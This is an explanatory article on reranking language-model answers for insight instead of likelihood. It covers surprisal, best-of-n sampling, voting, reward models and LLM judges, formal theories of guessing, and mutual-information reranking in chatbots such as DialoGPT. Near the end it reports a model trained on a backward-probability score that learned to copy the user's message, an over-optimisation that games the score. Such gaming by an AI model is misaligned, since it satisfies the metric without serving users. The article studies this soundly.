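# Reranking language-model answers for insight instead of likelihood

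## What a second-stage reranker does, and what "insightful" can mean

A reranker scores several finished answers to one question and reorders them. It suits language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can answer the same question many times and its answers differ. Developers mostly use rerankers to find the answer that is most likely to be correct or that users would like best. Some researchers and essayists have proposed using them to find the most insightful answer instead. This idea has no single founder and recurs in research on chatbot dialogue, in essays on machine creativity and in systems that rank research ideas.

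An insightful answer has to be true, informative and non-obvious. An answer is informative if it rules out many other possible answers, and non-obvious, roughly, if neither a competent reader nor the model would have given it first. The main objection to reranking for insight is that novelty is easier to score than truth, so the reranker may reward confident fabrication.

### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

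A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁ to y_T:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

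This product is the answer's likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the answer's surprisal. In base 2, a likelihood of one half is a surprisal of 1 bit, and a likelihood of one quarter is 2 bits. A surprisal of 18 bits is a likelihood of about 1 in 260,000, which is not unusually low for a single short sentence. Long answers tend to have lower likelihoods because their products have more factors. To offset this, rerankers often use the mean log-probability per token, which *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (Jain, Deoras and colleagues, 2023) describes as a common ranking score.

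The program can pick the most probable token every time, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature t before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2.

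Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that the most probable text was not the best text with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year. They gave it the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and searched for a high-probability continuation, keeping the 32 most probable partial texts at each step. The result repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish instead, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of drawing one. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in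 language generation*, proposed that good text generally has a surprisal close to the average for natural language, and that text well above or below that average reads worse. Their evidence, from human quality ratings, was preliminary. If they are right, ranking answers from most to least surprising is no better than ranking them from least to most surprising.

Newer models seldom get stuck in loops, but they still tend to write about commonplace ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The many rarer comparisons included a pickpocket (16.4%), a glacier (2.9%) and a calligrapher (2.7%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The experiment had no human comparison group,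 and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

Today's assistants sample their output, which is one reason they don't always produce the likeliest continuation of a text, although people often describe them that way. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets the default temperature in its API to 1.0 and warns that even 0.0 does not make the output fully deterministic. Pozo Ramos reports in *temperature*, a 2026 glossary entry on the site Real Python, that Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any value other than 1.0.

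Training also changes the probabilities. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on example answers, on human or machine preferences between answers, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. The likelihood the model then assigns to a sentence reflects what this training rewarded rather than how often people write that sentence. The training can also make answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through these stages and found that the loss of variety depended on the training data as well as the method. Preference data may contribute to this loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally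 correct answers. The same paper found that some fine-tuned models vary too much, so fine-tuning does not always make answers more alike.

### Best-of-n on one question

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n candidate answers from the model, a reranker scores each one, and the program returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each extra candidate adds less benefit than the one before but still takes as much computation to generate.

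Suppose someone asks, "How do I stop a loaf of bread from going stale?" and a model produces four candidate answers. The candidates and their scores are invented.

- **A.** Keep it in a sealed bag so it does not dry out.
- **B.** Keep it in the fridge, where the cold keeps it fresh.
- **C.** Slice it and freeze it. A fridge makes bread stale faster than a worktop does, because starch crystallises quickest just above freezing.
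- **D.** Keep it in the fridge beside a cut apple, whose vapour relaxes the gluten and softens the crumb.

Candidate C is right about the fridge. Cold speeds up staling, but it also slows mould, which is probably why so many people give the advice in B. A is true but incomplete. The apple's effect on gluten is made up.

| Candidate | Surprisal per token (bits) | Votes for its advice | Insight score, facts unchecked | Insight score, facts checked |
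|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sealed bag) | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B (fridge) | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C (freezer) | 3.0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| D (fridge and apple) | 4.5 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

A likelihood score ranks A first. A majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency, counts how many candidates reach the same answer regardless of wording, so the fridge wins with two of the four votes. An insight score ranks C first if the grader checks the facts, and D first if it does not.

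Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. Jain and colleagues extended it to open-ended text by scoring each candidate on its average similarity to all the others. In their simplest version, similarity is just the number of shared words. The method helped especially on programming tasks, but it is a poor fit for insight because it lowers a candidate's score for making a point that none of the others make.

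*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) found voting nearly perfect on questions where most of the samples were correct. But on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, voting over 32 samples picked a wrong answer on 24.7% of the questions that had both right and wrong samples, and a trained verifier cut that to 3.1%. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting settles on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it.

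Meanwhile, the chance that at least one candidate is good grows with the number of draws. If the model gives the freezer answer on one draw in ten, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for four draws, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Bay and Yearick call this chance coverage and distinguish it from selection, which means picking the right candidate without being told which it is. Reranking for insight is a selection problem in which the right candidate is, almost by definition, in the minority.

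A reranker can choose only among the candidates it receives, so if the model never produces the freezer answer, the reranker can't select it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves a formal version of this. Best-of-n does well when the model gives good answers enough probability, and for a model that does not, there are scoring functions on which it must fail. The time metaphors show how few unusual candidates there can be. Most of the rarer comparisons came from five models that tended to answer with a list, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in an answer that offered just one. A reranker that scores whole answers cannot select one comparison from a list. Changing the prompt helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of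 the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Where the scores come from

A grader is whatever supplies the reranker's scores. It may be a formula, such as mean log-probability or agreement with the other candidates. Formulas take little compute and give repeatable scores, but they use only probabilities and word patterns.

Developers train another kind of grader, the reward model, on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The model usually gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts these numbers so that the probability of answer a beating answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Developers also use reward models to train chatbots, but in best-of-n the reward model serves "as a reranker rather than as a training objective" (*Reinforcement Learning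 from Human Feedback*, 2026). *RewardBench 2* (2025) had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidates on seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual questions and following instructions. The models' scores on the paper's own benchmark correlated at 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did. None of the test sets measures whether an answer is non-obvious, so the result is only weak evidence of how well reward models pick insightful answers.

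A developer can also prompt a general language model to grade answers without training it for the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical templates. In one, the model scores an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, it picks the better of two answers, which is called pairwise comparison. To grade for insight, a developer would replace those criteria with words like "specific" and "non-obvious", and the results would then depend on how the model interprets those words. People can grade too, and their judgments of novelty are usually the standard for evaluating other graders, but human grading is slow and expensive.

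Whether a judge scores answers individually or compares them in pairs can greatly affect how well it picks the best one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the reference ratings across the whole data set, but picking the top-scoring candidate achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. Much of the correlation arose because some prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking directly which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%. That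 set included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which make both figures look better.

Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 6 for four candidates and 120 for sixteen. Pairwise comparison can also be easier to fool than absolute scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave the weaker answers irrelevant features of a kind that model graders favour. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. That vulnerability matters for an insight reranker because an impressive-sounding mechanism, like the one in candidate D, may act as such a feature.

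### Three meanings of "non-obvious"

People who call an answer non-obvious may mean that it is improbable under the model, specific to the question, or new to the reader. An answer can have one of these properties without the others. They often occur together, though, and candidate C has all three for most people who ask about bread.

Improbability is the easiest to measure because the model already computes surprisal. But surprisal depends on wording as much as on content. "Immure thy loaf in a pouch that admits no air" has a far higher surprisal than candidate A, though it gives the same advice.

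An answer is more specific the fewer other questions it would suit. "Keep it in a sealed bag" also works for biscuits, coffee and dried herbs, while the point about starch applies to bread and not much else. A specific answer can still be probable. If the user had asked, "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", the starch explanation would be one of the most likely replies, yet it would still be new to many of the people asking.

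Whether an answer is new depends on who reads it. A baker has known about starch for years, and a child may never have thought of the sealed bag. The model's probabilities are a poor guide to newness because its training text includes baking manuals that most readers will never open. To judge newness, a grader needs to know or assume something about the reader.

An answer can have all of these properties and still be false. Candidate D is improbable and specific to bread, and even a baker won't have heard it before, because it is false. Specific claims also have more ways to be wrong, because they rule out more.

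## Why a good answer need not be the most probable one

A reranker that always chose the answer most likely to be true would favour answers with hardly any content, because specific claims have more ways to be wrong. When people guess, though, they often give a specific answer that is more likely to be false than true, and their listeners find this reasonable. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) explains why. This explanation is the best argument for ranking answers by something other than probability, and it also shows the limits of that argument.

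### The law-school case

Latif has to choose between four law schools that have accepted him. Nobody knows his preferences, but of earlier applicants with the same four offers, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University (NYU). "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go. "Not Yale" is an odd guess, although it is much more likely to be true (62%). "Yale or Harvard" (68%) also sounds fine, while "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds bizarre despite being slightly more probable (70%).

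Dorst and Mandelkern propose that a guesser wants to be right and also wants to narrow down the possibilities. They treat a question as a list of complete answers, exactly one of which is true, and measure a guess's informativeness as the share of complete answers it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, "Yale or Harvard" rules out two, and "one of those four" rules out none. A false guess is worth nothing. A true guess is worth J raised to the power of its informativeness, where J is a number, at least 1, that represents how much the guesser values informativeness. The expected value of a guess g is therefore:

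V(g) = P(g) × J^(share of complete answers that g rules out)

If J is 1, the second factor is always 1, so only probability counts. If J is 10, a true answer that rules out almost every possibility is worth about ten times as much as a true answer that rules out none.

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value at J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
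| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Harvard | 30% | 3/4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| Not Yale | 62% | 1/4 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.15 |

As J rises, the best guess gets shorter. Dropping NYU from the full list lowers the probability that the guess is true from 1 to 0.88 but multiplies the value of a true guess by J^(1/4), so it gives a better guess once J exceeds (1/0.88)⁴, or 1.67. Dropping Stanford as well is better above (0.88/0.68)⁴, or 2.80, and dropping Harvard too, which leaves only "Yale", is better above (0.68/0.38)⁴, or 10.25.

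Dorst and Mandelkern don't think there is one correct J. They suggest that people change J from one question to the next, and that listeners can tell roughly which value a speaker is using from phrases like "definitely" and "I'd guess".

A chatbot could reply that Latif's choice will depend on his priorities. That is almost certainly true, but it would fit nearly any question about a decision. The formula provides a principled basis for ranking "Yale" higher.

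### Older versions of the idea

William James wrote in the 1890s that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Karl Popper applied a similar idea to science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He argued that scientists should look for theories with a lot of content, which are improbable because they rule out so much. A forecast that share prices will rise by 4% to 6% has more content than a forecast that they will move, and is much easier to refute.

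In 1967, Isaac Levi proposed a formula for the tradeoff between content and probability. As Dorst and Mandelkern restate it, a guess's value is its probability minus q × k/n, where n is the number of complete answers, k is the number the guess leaves open, and q is the guesser's boldness, from 0 to 1. In effect, the guesser rules out every complete answer whose probability is below q/n. With four schools, that threshold is at most 25%, so even the boldest guesser answers "Yale or Harvard" rather than just "Yale".

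Dorst and Mandelkern object to how Levi's formula ranks the guesses below the best one. If the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" scores 0.38 − q/2. When q is above 0.76, that score is negative, so "yes" ranks below the contradiction "he will and he won't", which scores 0. This matters for a reranker because its candidates seldom include the ideal answer, and it still has to order them.

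Huber (2007), in *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, states a more general condition for comparing scientific theories, under which the more informative theory should be preferred if it is only slightly less plausible. Huber leaves open how to measure informativeness and plausibility, and most of the later disagreement is about this.

### Why the trade-off never favours "Harvard"

Dorst and Mandelkern adopt a rule called Filtering from Holguín's *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022). Under this rule, a guess that includes one complete answer must also include every more probable one. "Yale or Harvard" obeys it, but "Harvard" and "not Yale" break it because they leave out Yale, which is more probable.

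The rule follows from the formula. A guess that breaks the rule includes a less probable answer and leaves out a more probable one. Swapping the two gives a guess that rules out just as many answers and is more likely to be true, so it is better whatever the value of J. In the table, "Harvard" is worth 79% of "Yale" in every column.

The trade-off between truth and informativeness justifies choosing a specific answer over a vague one, but never a less probable answer over a more probable one that is equally specific. This seriously limits the case for reranking by insight. Popper's preference for content doesn't remove this limit, because "NYU", though improbable, has no more content than "Yale". If insight were only a matter of truth and informativeness, the best specific answer would always be the most probable specific answer, which is often the obvious one.

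However, the probability in Filtering is the probability that an answer is true, not the likelihood a model assigns to its text. In the bread example, the fridge answer had a higher likelihood than the freezer answer but was false, so a reranker that checks the facts can choose the freezer answer without breaking the rule.

Better evidence can also make a specific answer more probable. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) illustrates this by estimating how many piano tuners work in Chicago. A guesser might start with a range of 10 to 10,000, then assume 3 million people, four to a household, and a piano in one household out of 50, which makes 15,000 pianos. At three tunings a year each, the pianos need 45,000 tunings a year. A tuner who does three a day for 150 days a year does 450, so the city needs about 100 tuners. Even if this estimate could be off by a factor of ten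 either way, the range shrinks to between 10 and 1,000. The guesser can now give a narrower answer with the same confidence.

Filtering also depends on the question's wording. For "Where will Latif go?" the best single-school guess is "Yale", but for "Will Latif go to Yale?" the best guess is "no", at 62%. Dorst and Mandelkern accept both. Teague objects in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* that the two guesses contradict each other, and that people often answer a large question by asking smaller ones. If someone asked about each school in turn, the best guess would be "no" all four times, although Latif is certain to go to one of them. A grader that rejected every candidate more likely to be false than true would make the same mistake and reject all four schools. It could avoid this by comparing the candidates with one another, which would lead it to pick Yale.

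### Disputes about the formula

In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper keeps the general idea, including Filtering, but argues that Dorst and Mandelkern measure informativeness badly. One objection is that a guesser whose J is 4 is indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails" for a fair coin, but prefers to name exactly four of the six numbers for a fair die. Skipper finds this strange, because the guesser has no evidence favouring one outcome over another in either case. At fair odds, a risk-neutral gambler would be equally happy to bet on one number or several, and Skipper thinks some value of J should make a guesser neutral in the same way.

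Another objection uses a golf tournament that Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning. Phil Mickelson has a 1% chance, and the other players share the remaining 1%. If the question groups those players as "other", "Woods" beats "Woods or Mickelson" for any J above 1.03. Listing them separately shrinks the difference between the shares of the field that the two guesses rule out. With J at 5, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once the list has 157 other players, although neither man's chances have changed. Dorst and Mandelkern regard some of these effects as realistic, since two favourites stand out more against a crowd of outsiders than against one serious rival. Skipper replies that it would be odd to switch from "Woods" to "Woods or Mickelson" because a hundred amateurs had replaced one professional whose chance of winning equalled their combined chance.

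Skipper's alternative measures informativeness as the natural logarithm of n/k, where n is again the number of complete answers and k is the number the guess leaves open. The value of a guess is P(g) × J^(ln(n/k)), which equals P(g) × (n/k)^(ln J). When two guesses answer the same question, n cancels out of the comparison, so splitting up the unmentioned players makes no difference. If all outcomes are equally likely and J is e (about 2.72), every guess has the same value. In the law-school case, the winning guesses come in the same order as before, with switches at J values of about 1.56, 1.89 and 2.32.

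For a reranker, the golf objection is the more important one. Nobody can list every possible answer to "How do I stop a loaf of bread from going stale?" If there were a thousand, naming one would rule out 99.9% of them and naming two would rule out 99.8%. Dorst and Mandelkern's formula would then give almost no extra credit for naming one answer instead of two, and the best guess would be a long list. Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, points out that their measure breaks down when there are infinitely many answers, and instead measures informativeness by counting the answers a guess leaves open. On this account, a person believes the most informative answer that is at least t times as probable as its equally informative rivals. "Yale" passes if t is below about 1.27, and at higher values the rule selects a less specific answer. A developer could use a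 margin like this to stop a reranker from choosing between specific candidates that are almost equally probable.

*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes an experiment that tested the original formula. Participants saw a box of 12 balls in four colours and guessed which colour someone would draw, naming as many colours as they liked. When there were three balls of each colour, almost everyone named all four. When one colour had nine balls, most people named only that one. With six, three, two and one, about half named one colour and half named two. The formula fitted these choices well, but it failed on a box with five, three, three and one. It predicted that most people would name two colours, but most named one or three. Skipper's formula does better here because no value of J makes two colours the best guess.

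*Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) explains the failure differently. It proposes that a guess compresses the speaker's beliefs about everything that might happen. The listener assumes that the outcomes named in the guess are equally probable and that all others are less probable, and the speaker picks the guess that gives the listener the picture closest to the speaker's own beliefs. In the box with two colours tied at three balls, naming only one of them would wrongly suggest that it was more common. On this theory, a listener who hears "Harvard" will conclude that Harvard is the most probable answer. If that is right, a reranker that returns a non-obvious answer without warning may lead readers to think it is the most probable one.

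Linnemann and Azhar avoid the dispute over measures by not using a value function. They plot each guess by its probability and its informativeness, and discard any guess if another is at least as good on both and better on at least one. Economists call the remaining guesses a Pareto front. In the law-school case, the front consists of the four guesses that Filtering allows, and the theory doesn't rank them. This approach requires fewer assumptions than the formulas, but a reranker has to return one answer, so its developer would still need another way to choose among the guesses on the front.

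### Detail can make an answer seem more probable

People may confuse how good a guess is with how probable it is. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most participants (85%) chose the second description, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

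Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that the participants were judging the descriptions as guesses. Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which makes four complete answers. The longer description rules out three of them and the shorter one rules out two. If there is an 80% chance that Linda is a feminist given that she is a bank teller, the longer description is the better guess for any J above 2.44, much lower than the 10.25 needed for "Yale".

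They also cite an experiment by Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi about a man called Mark and a lottery with 100 tickets. The more tickets Mark held, the more often participants rated "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" as more probable than "Mark is a scientist". Linnemann and Azhar's alternative explanation is that people have only a rough sense of the two probabilities, treat them as equal when they are close, and let the extra detail decide. Under either explanation, a person grading a chatbot's answers may rate an answer, like the one about the apple, as more likely to be true because it is detailed.

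### When the reader already has the obvious answer

None of these formulas scores an answer higher for being non-obvious. The best reason to do so is that the reader may already know the obvious answer. Dorst and Mandelkern's model can account for this because it counts only the possibilities that the speaker and listener have not yet ruled out. Telling listeners something they already take for granted rules out nothing, so it is uninformative to them.

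Suppose a friend of Latif's already knows that Yale is the favourite and asks where he will go if he turns Yale down. Harvard's chance is now 30 out of 62, or 48%, against 32% for Stanford and 19% for NYU. "Harvard" is the best single-school guess, and it satisfies Filtering because the question now excludes Yale.

Latif can attend only one school, but many questions have several true answers at once. Keeping bread in a sealed bag and freezing it both work, so a reranker can ask which piece of advice would do its readers more good. Suppose that a true answer is worth 1 to each reader who didn't already know it, and that a false answer costs L to each reader who hadn't already heard it. Readers believe what they read, and an answer they have already heard does them neither good nor harm. If p is the probability that the answer is true and s is the share of readers to whom it is new, its average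 value per reader is:

value = s × (p − (1 − p) × L)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the obvious answer is 60% likely to be true and new to 5% of readers, while the non-obvious answer is 20% likely to be true and new to 90%. Let L be the harm a new falsehood does, relative to the good a new truth does. The obvious answer is then worth 0.03 − 0.02L and the non-obvious one 0.18 − 0.72L. The non-obvious answer is worth more only if L is below 0.15/0.70, or about a fifth.

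| Cost of a new falsehood (L) | Value of obvious answer | Value of non-obvious answer | Chance of truth the non-obvious answer would need to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.108 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | −0.180 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.010 | −0.540 | 51% |
| 2 | −0.010 | −1.260 | 66% |

A low L is plausible in brainstorming, where people expect most ideas to fail and can easily discard the bad ones, but not for a question about the dose of a medicine. An answer is worth giving only if its chance of being true is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% when L is 1 and 80% when L is 4. If neither answer reaches that level, it is better to give no answer.

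Assuming that repeating a familiar answer does no harm overrates the obvious answer. Someone who half-believes that the fridge keeps bread fresh may believe it more firmly after a chatbot repeats it. Counting that harm would lower the value of popular falsehoods and make the non-obvious answer easier to justify.

A reranker would have to estimate both p and s. A mutual-information score, which compares a reply's probability with and without the user's prompt, can detect generic replies but not what a particular reader knows. An error in p also matters more when s is large. With L at 1, an answer that is 20% likely to be true is worth −0.54 if it is new to 90% of readers and −0.60 if it is new to all of them, so more novelty makes it worse. If it were 60% likely to be true and new to 90% of readers, it would be worth 0.18, 18 times the value of the obvious answer. This is a reason to check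 that an answer is correct before rewarding its novelty.

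## Rerankers that penalise generic text: chatbot replies and quotations

In the mid-2010s, researchers began training neural networks to hold conversations, and many of these chatbots kept giving the same few dull replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles. Four phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. To fix this, they lowered the score of any reply that would suit almost any message, an early example of reranking for content instead of likelihood.

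### Why likelihood favours "I don't know"

When the message was "What is your name?", the chatbot gave "I don't know" a mean log-probability of −0.91 per token and "My name is Robert" −1.55. Values closer to zero mean more probable text, so "I don't know" ranked higher.

People know their own names, but "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the subtitle lines, after all sorts of messages. Probability is also divided among the many possible specific replies. Li's later thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that interesting replies differ from each other more than dull ones do. Suppose 90% of people asked their name reply with a name, spread evenly over 1,000 names, and 1% say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of 0.09%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply.

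Li and colleagues write S for the source message and T for the target reply. A standard chatbot looks for the T with the highest log p(T|S). They based their replacement on mutual information, which measures how much more often S and T occur together than they would by chance:

log [ p(S, T) / (p(S) × p(T)) ]

Because p(S, T) equals p(T|S) × p(S), the p(S) cancels and leaves log p(T|S) − log p(T). They then added a number λ to control the strength of the penalty:

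score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T) is the probability that a language model gives the reply without seeing any message. At λ = 0 the score is ordinary likelihood. As λ rises, the score penalises replies more heavily for being common regardless of the message.

The table below shows new scores for replies to two questions. The replies' probabilities given the question are from Li and colleagues, and their probabilities without the question are invented.

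| Question | Reply | Log-probability given the question | Log-probability without it (invented) | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | −1.2 | −0.31 |
| What is your name? | My name is Robert. | −1.55 | −2.8 | −0.15 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | −1.2 | −0.19 |
| How old are you? | Twenty-five. | −1.64 | −3.2 | −0.04 |

With these numbers, "My name is Robert" overtakes "I don't know" once λ exceeds 0.40, and "Twenty-five" does so once λ exceeds about 0.43.

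### From a penalty to a reranker

The penalty on p(T) also lowers the scores of grammatical sentences, because they are more probable than garbled ones. For example, the scrambled reply "Name Robert is my" might have a log-probability of −6 without the question. If the chatbot also gives it −6 with the question, its score at λ = 0.5 is −3 and it loses easily. But if the chatbot overestimates it at −2.5, its score is +0.5 and it beats everything in the table. Li and colleagues found that such errors happened in practice. They had applied this score while the chatbot was still choosing words, so the search could reach any badly estimated text. They reduced the problem by penalising only the first few words of a reply. Those words largely determine the rest, and the garbled passages tended to come later.

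Their other version avoids p(T). Bayes' theorem gives log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T). Substituting this into the score produces:

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it can't affect the ranking and they dropped it. That leaves a weighted sum of two probabilities, one for the reply given the message and one for the message given the reply. To estimate the second, they trained another network on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped. This backward probability measures how specific a reply is. "I don't know" could follow thousands of questions, so it gives the backward network little help in guessing which one someone asked, while "My name is Robert" makes the question easy to guess.

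A program can't calculate p(S|T) until it has the whole reply, and it can't try every possible reply. Li and colleagues therefore had the ordinary chatbot produce a long list of probable replies, then reranked the list using the two-way score plus a term for length. Most of the replies were grammatical because the chatbot had proposed them.

The list came from beam search, which kept the 200 most probable partial replies at each word. Keeping 20 instead still produced an average of 173 finished candidates per message and lowered the quality score by only 0.14 points. According to the thesis, however, beam search often returns candidates that differ only in punctuation or a word ending, which leaves the reranker little to choose between. The thesis proposes a modified search that penalises the second, third and later continuations of the same partial reply, so that more of the remaining candidates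 start differently.

### What improved, and how they measured it

Li and colleagues tested both versions on Twitter conversations and on dialogue from films. They scored quality with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with human-written replies. They measured variety with distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words.

| System | BLEU, Twitter | Distinct-2, Twitter | BLEU, films | Distinct-2, films |
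|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Penalty on generic first words | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Two-way reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

On Twitter, two-way reranking did best on both measures. On films, the penalty did better because two-way reranking was limited by the coverage problem. The candidates were already so dull that picking the best of them helped less.

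The Twitter test favoured interesting replies. The data set's creators had chosen conversations partly for how relevant and interesting the replies were, so a dull reply was unlikely to match them. Li and colleagues also tuned λ to maximise BLEU on conversations chosen in the same way. The results show that the method produces replies closer to interesting human ones, but not whether it produces replies closer to typical human ones.

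The human evaluation was also biased towards specific replies. Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and were told to prefer the more specific one. They preferred two-way reranking to the standard chatbot by a mean of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.14. Other judges, without that instruction, gave the reranked replies an average of 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but they didn't rate any other system for comparison.

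The judges did not always prefer the system with more varied replies. An older system that treated replying as translation had a distinct-2 of 0.351, higher than that of any of the neural chatbots, but the judges still preferred two-way reranking by 0.29.

### A score with no term for truth

Both formulas use only the probabilities of text, so neither measures whether a reply is true. After Li and colleagues applied mutual information, the top replies to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four", "Five", "15", "Eight" and "Long". The chatbot had no age, so every age it gave was made up. When asked its name, it offered "Blue!", "Peter", "Tyler" and "Daniel".

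The score separates specific replies from generic ones, but the backward probability can't show which specific reply is true, because "Five" and "Twenty-eight" both make it obvious that someone asked about age. If the chatbot had been answering factual questions, the same method would have pushed it from an honest "I don't know" towards a guess.

This weakness is less noticeable in small talk than in advice, since few people mind whether a chatbot says it is 24 or 28. The made-up answer about keeping bread in the fridge beside a cut apple would get a high backward score, because anyone who read it could guess the question.

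### DialoGPT and later chatbots

Four years later, researchers at Microsoft applied the method to a much larger model. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. They also removed some dull replies before training by discarding those made up almost entirely of very common three-word sequences, about 1% of the data.

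For each message, DialoGPT sampled 16 replies, and a backward model of the same size picked the reply that made the message easiest to predict. Unlike the 2015 reranker, this one used only the backward probability. Compared with always choosing the most probable next token, it raised distinct-2 from 26% to 46%, while BLEU for sequences of up to four words fell from 4.56% to 3.94%.

Human judges liked the result. On 2,000 messages, three judges each compared reranked replies with replies from the same model without reranking.

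| Question to the judges | Preferred reranked reply | Preferred plain reply | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more relevant? | 52% | 40% | 9% |
| Which is more informative? | 54% | 41% | 4% |
| Which is more likely to be from a human? | 54% | 41% | 5% |

The judges even found the reranked replies slightly more informative than human ones (50% to 46%), though they weren't asked whether the replies were true. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes the judges didn't know. The reranked replies were also longer (about 17 words to 12), which may have made them seem more informative.

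The DialoGPT team also tried training the model to maximise the backward probability directly. The score rose steadily, but the model ended up repeating the user's message word for word. A copy makes the original message easy to predict, so it scores nearly perfectly while adding nothing to the conversation. This is over-optimisation, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. Reranking 16 samples is safer because the reranker can pick a copied reply only if the model happens to produce one, though that would happen more often with many more samples.

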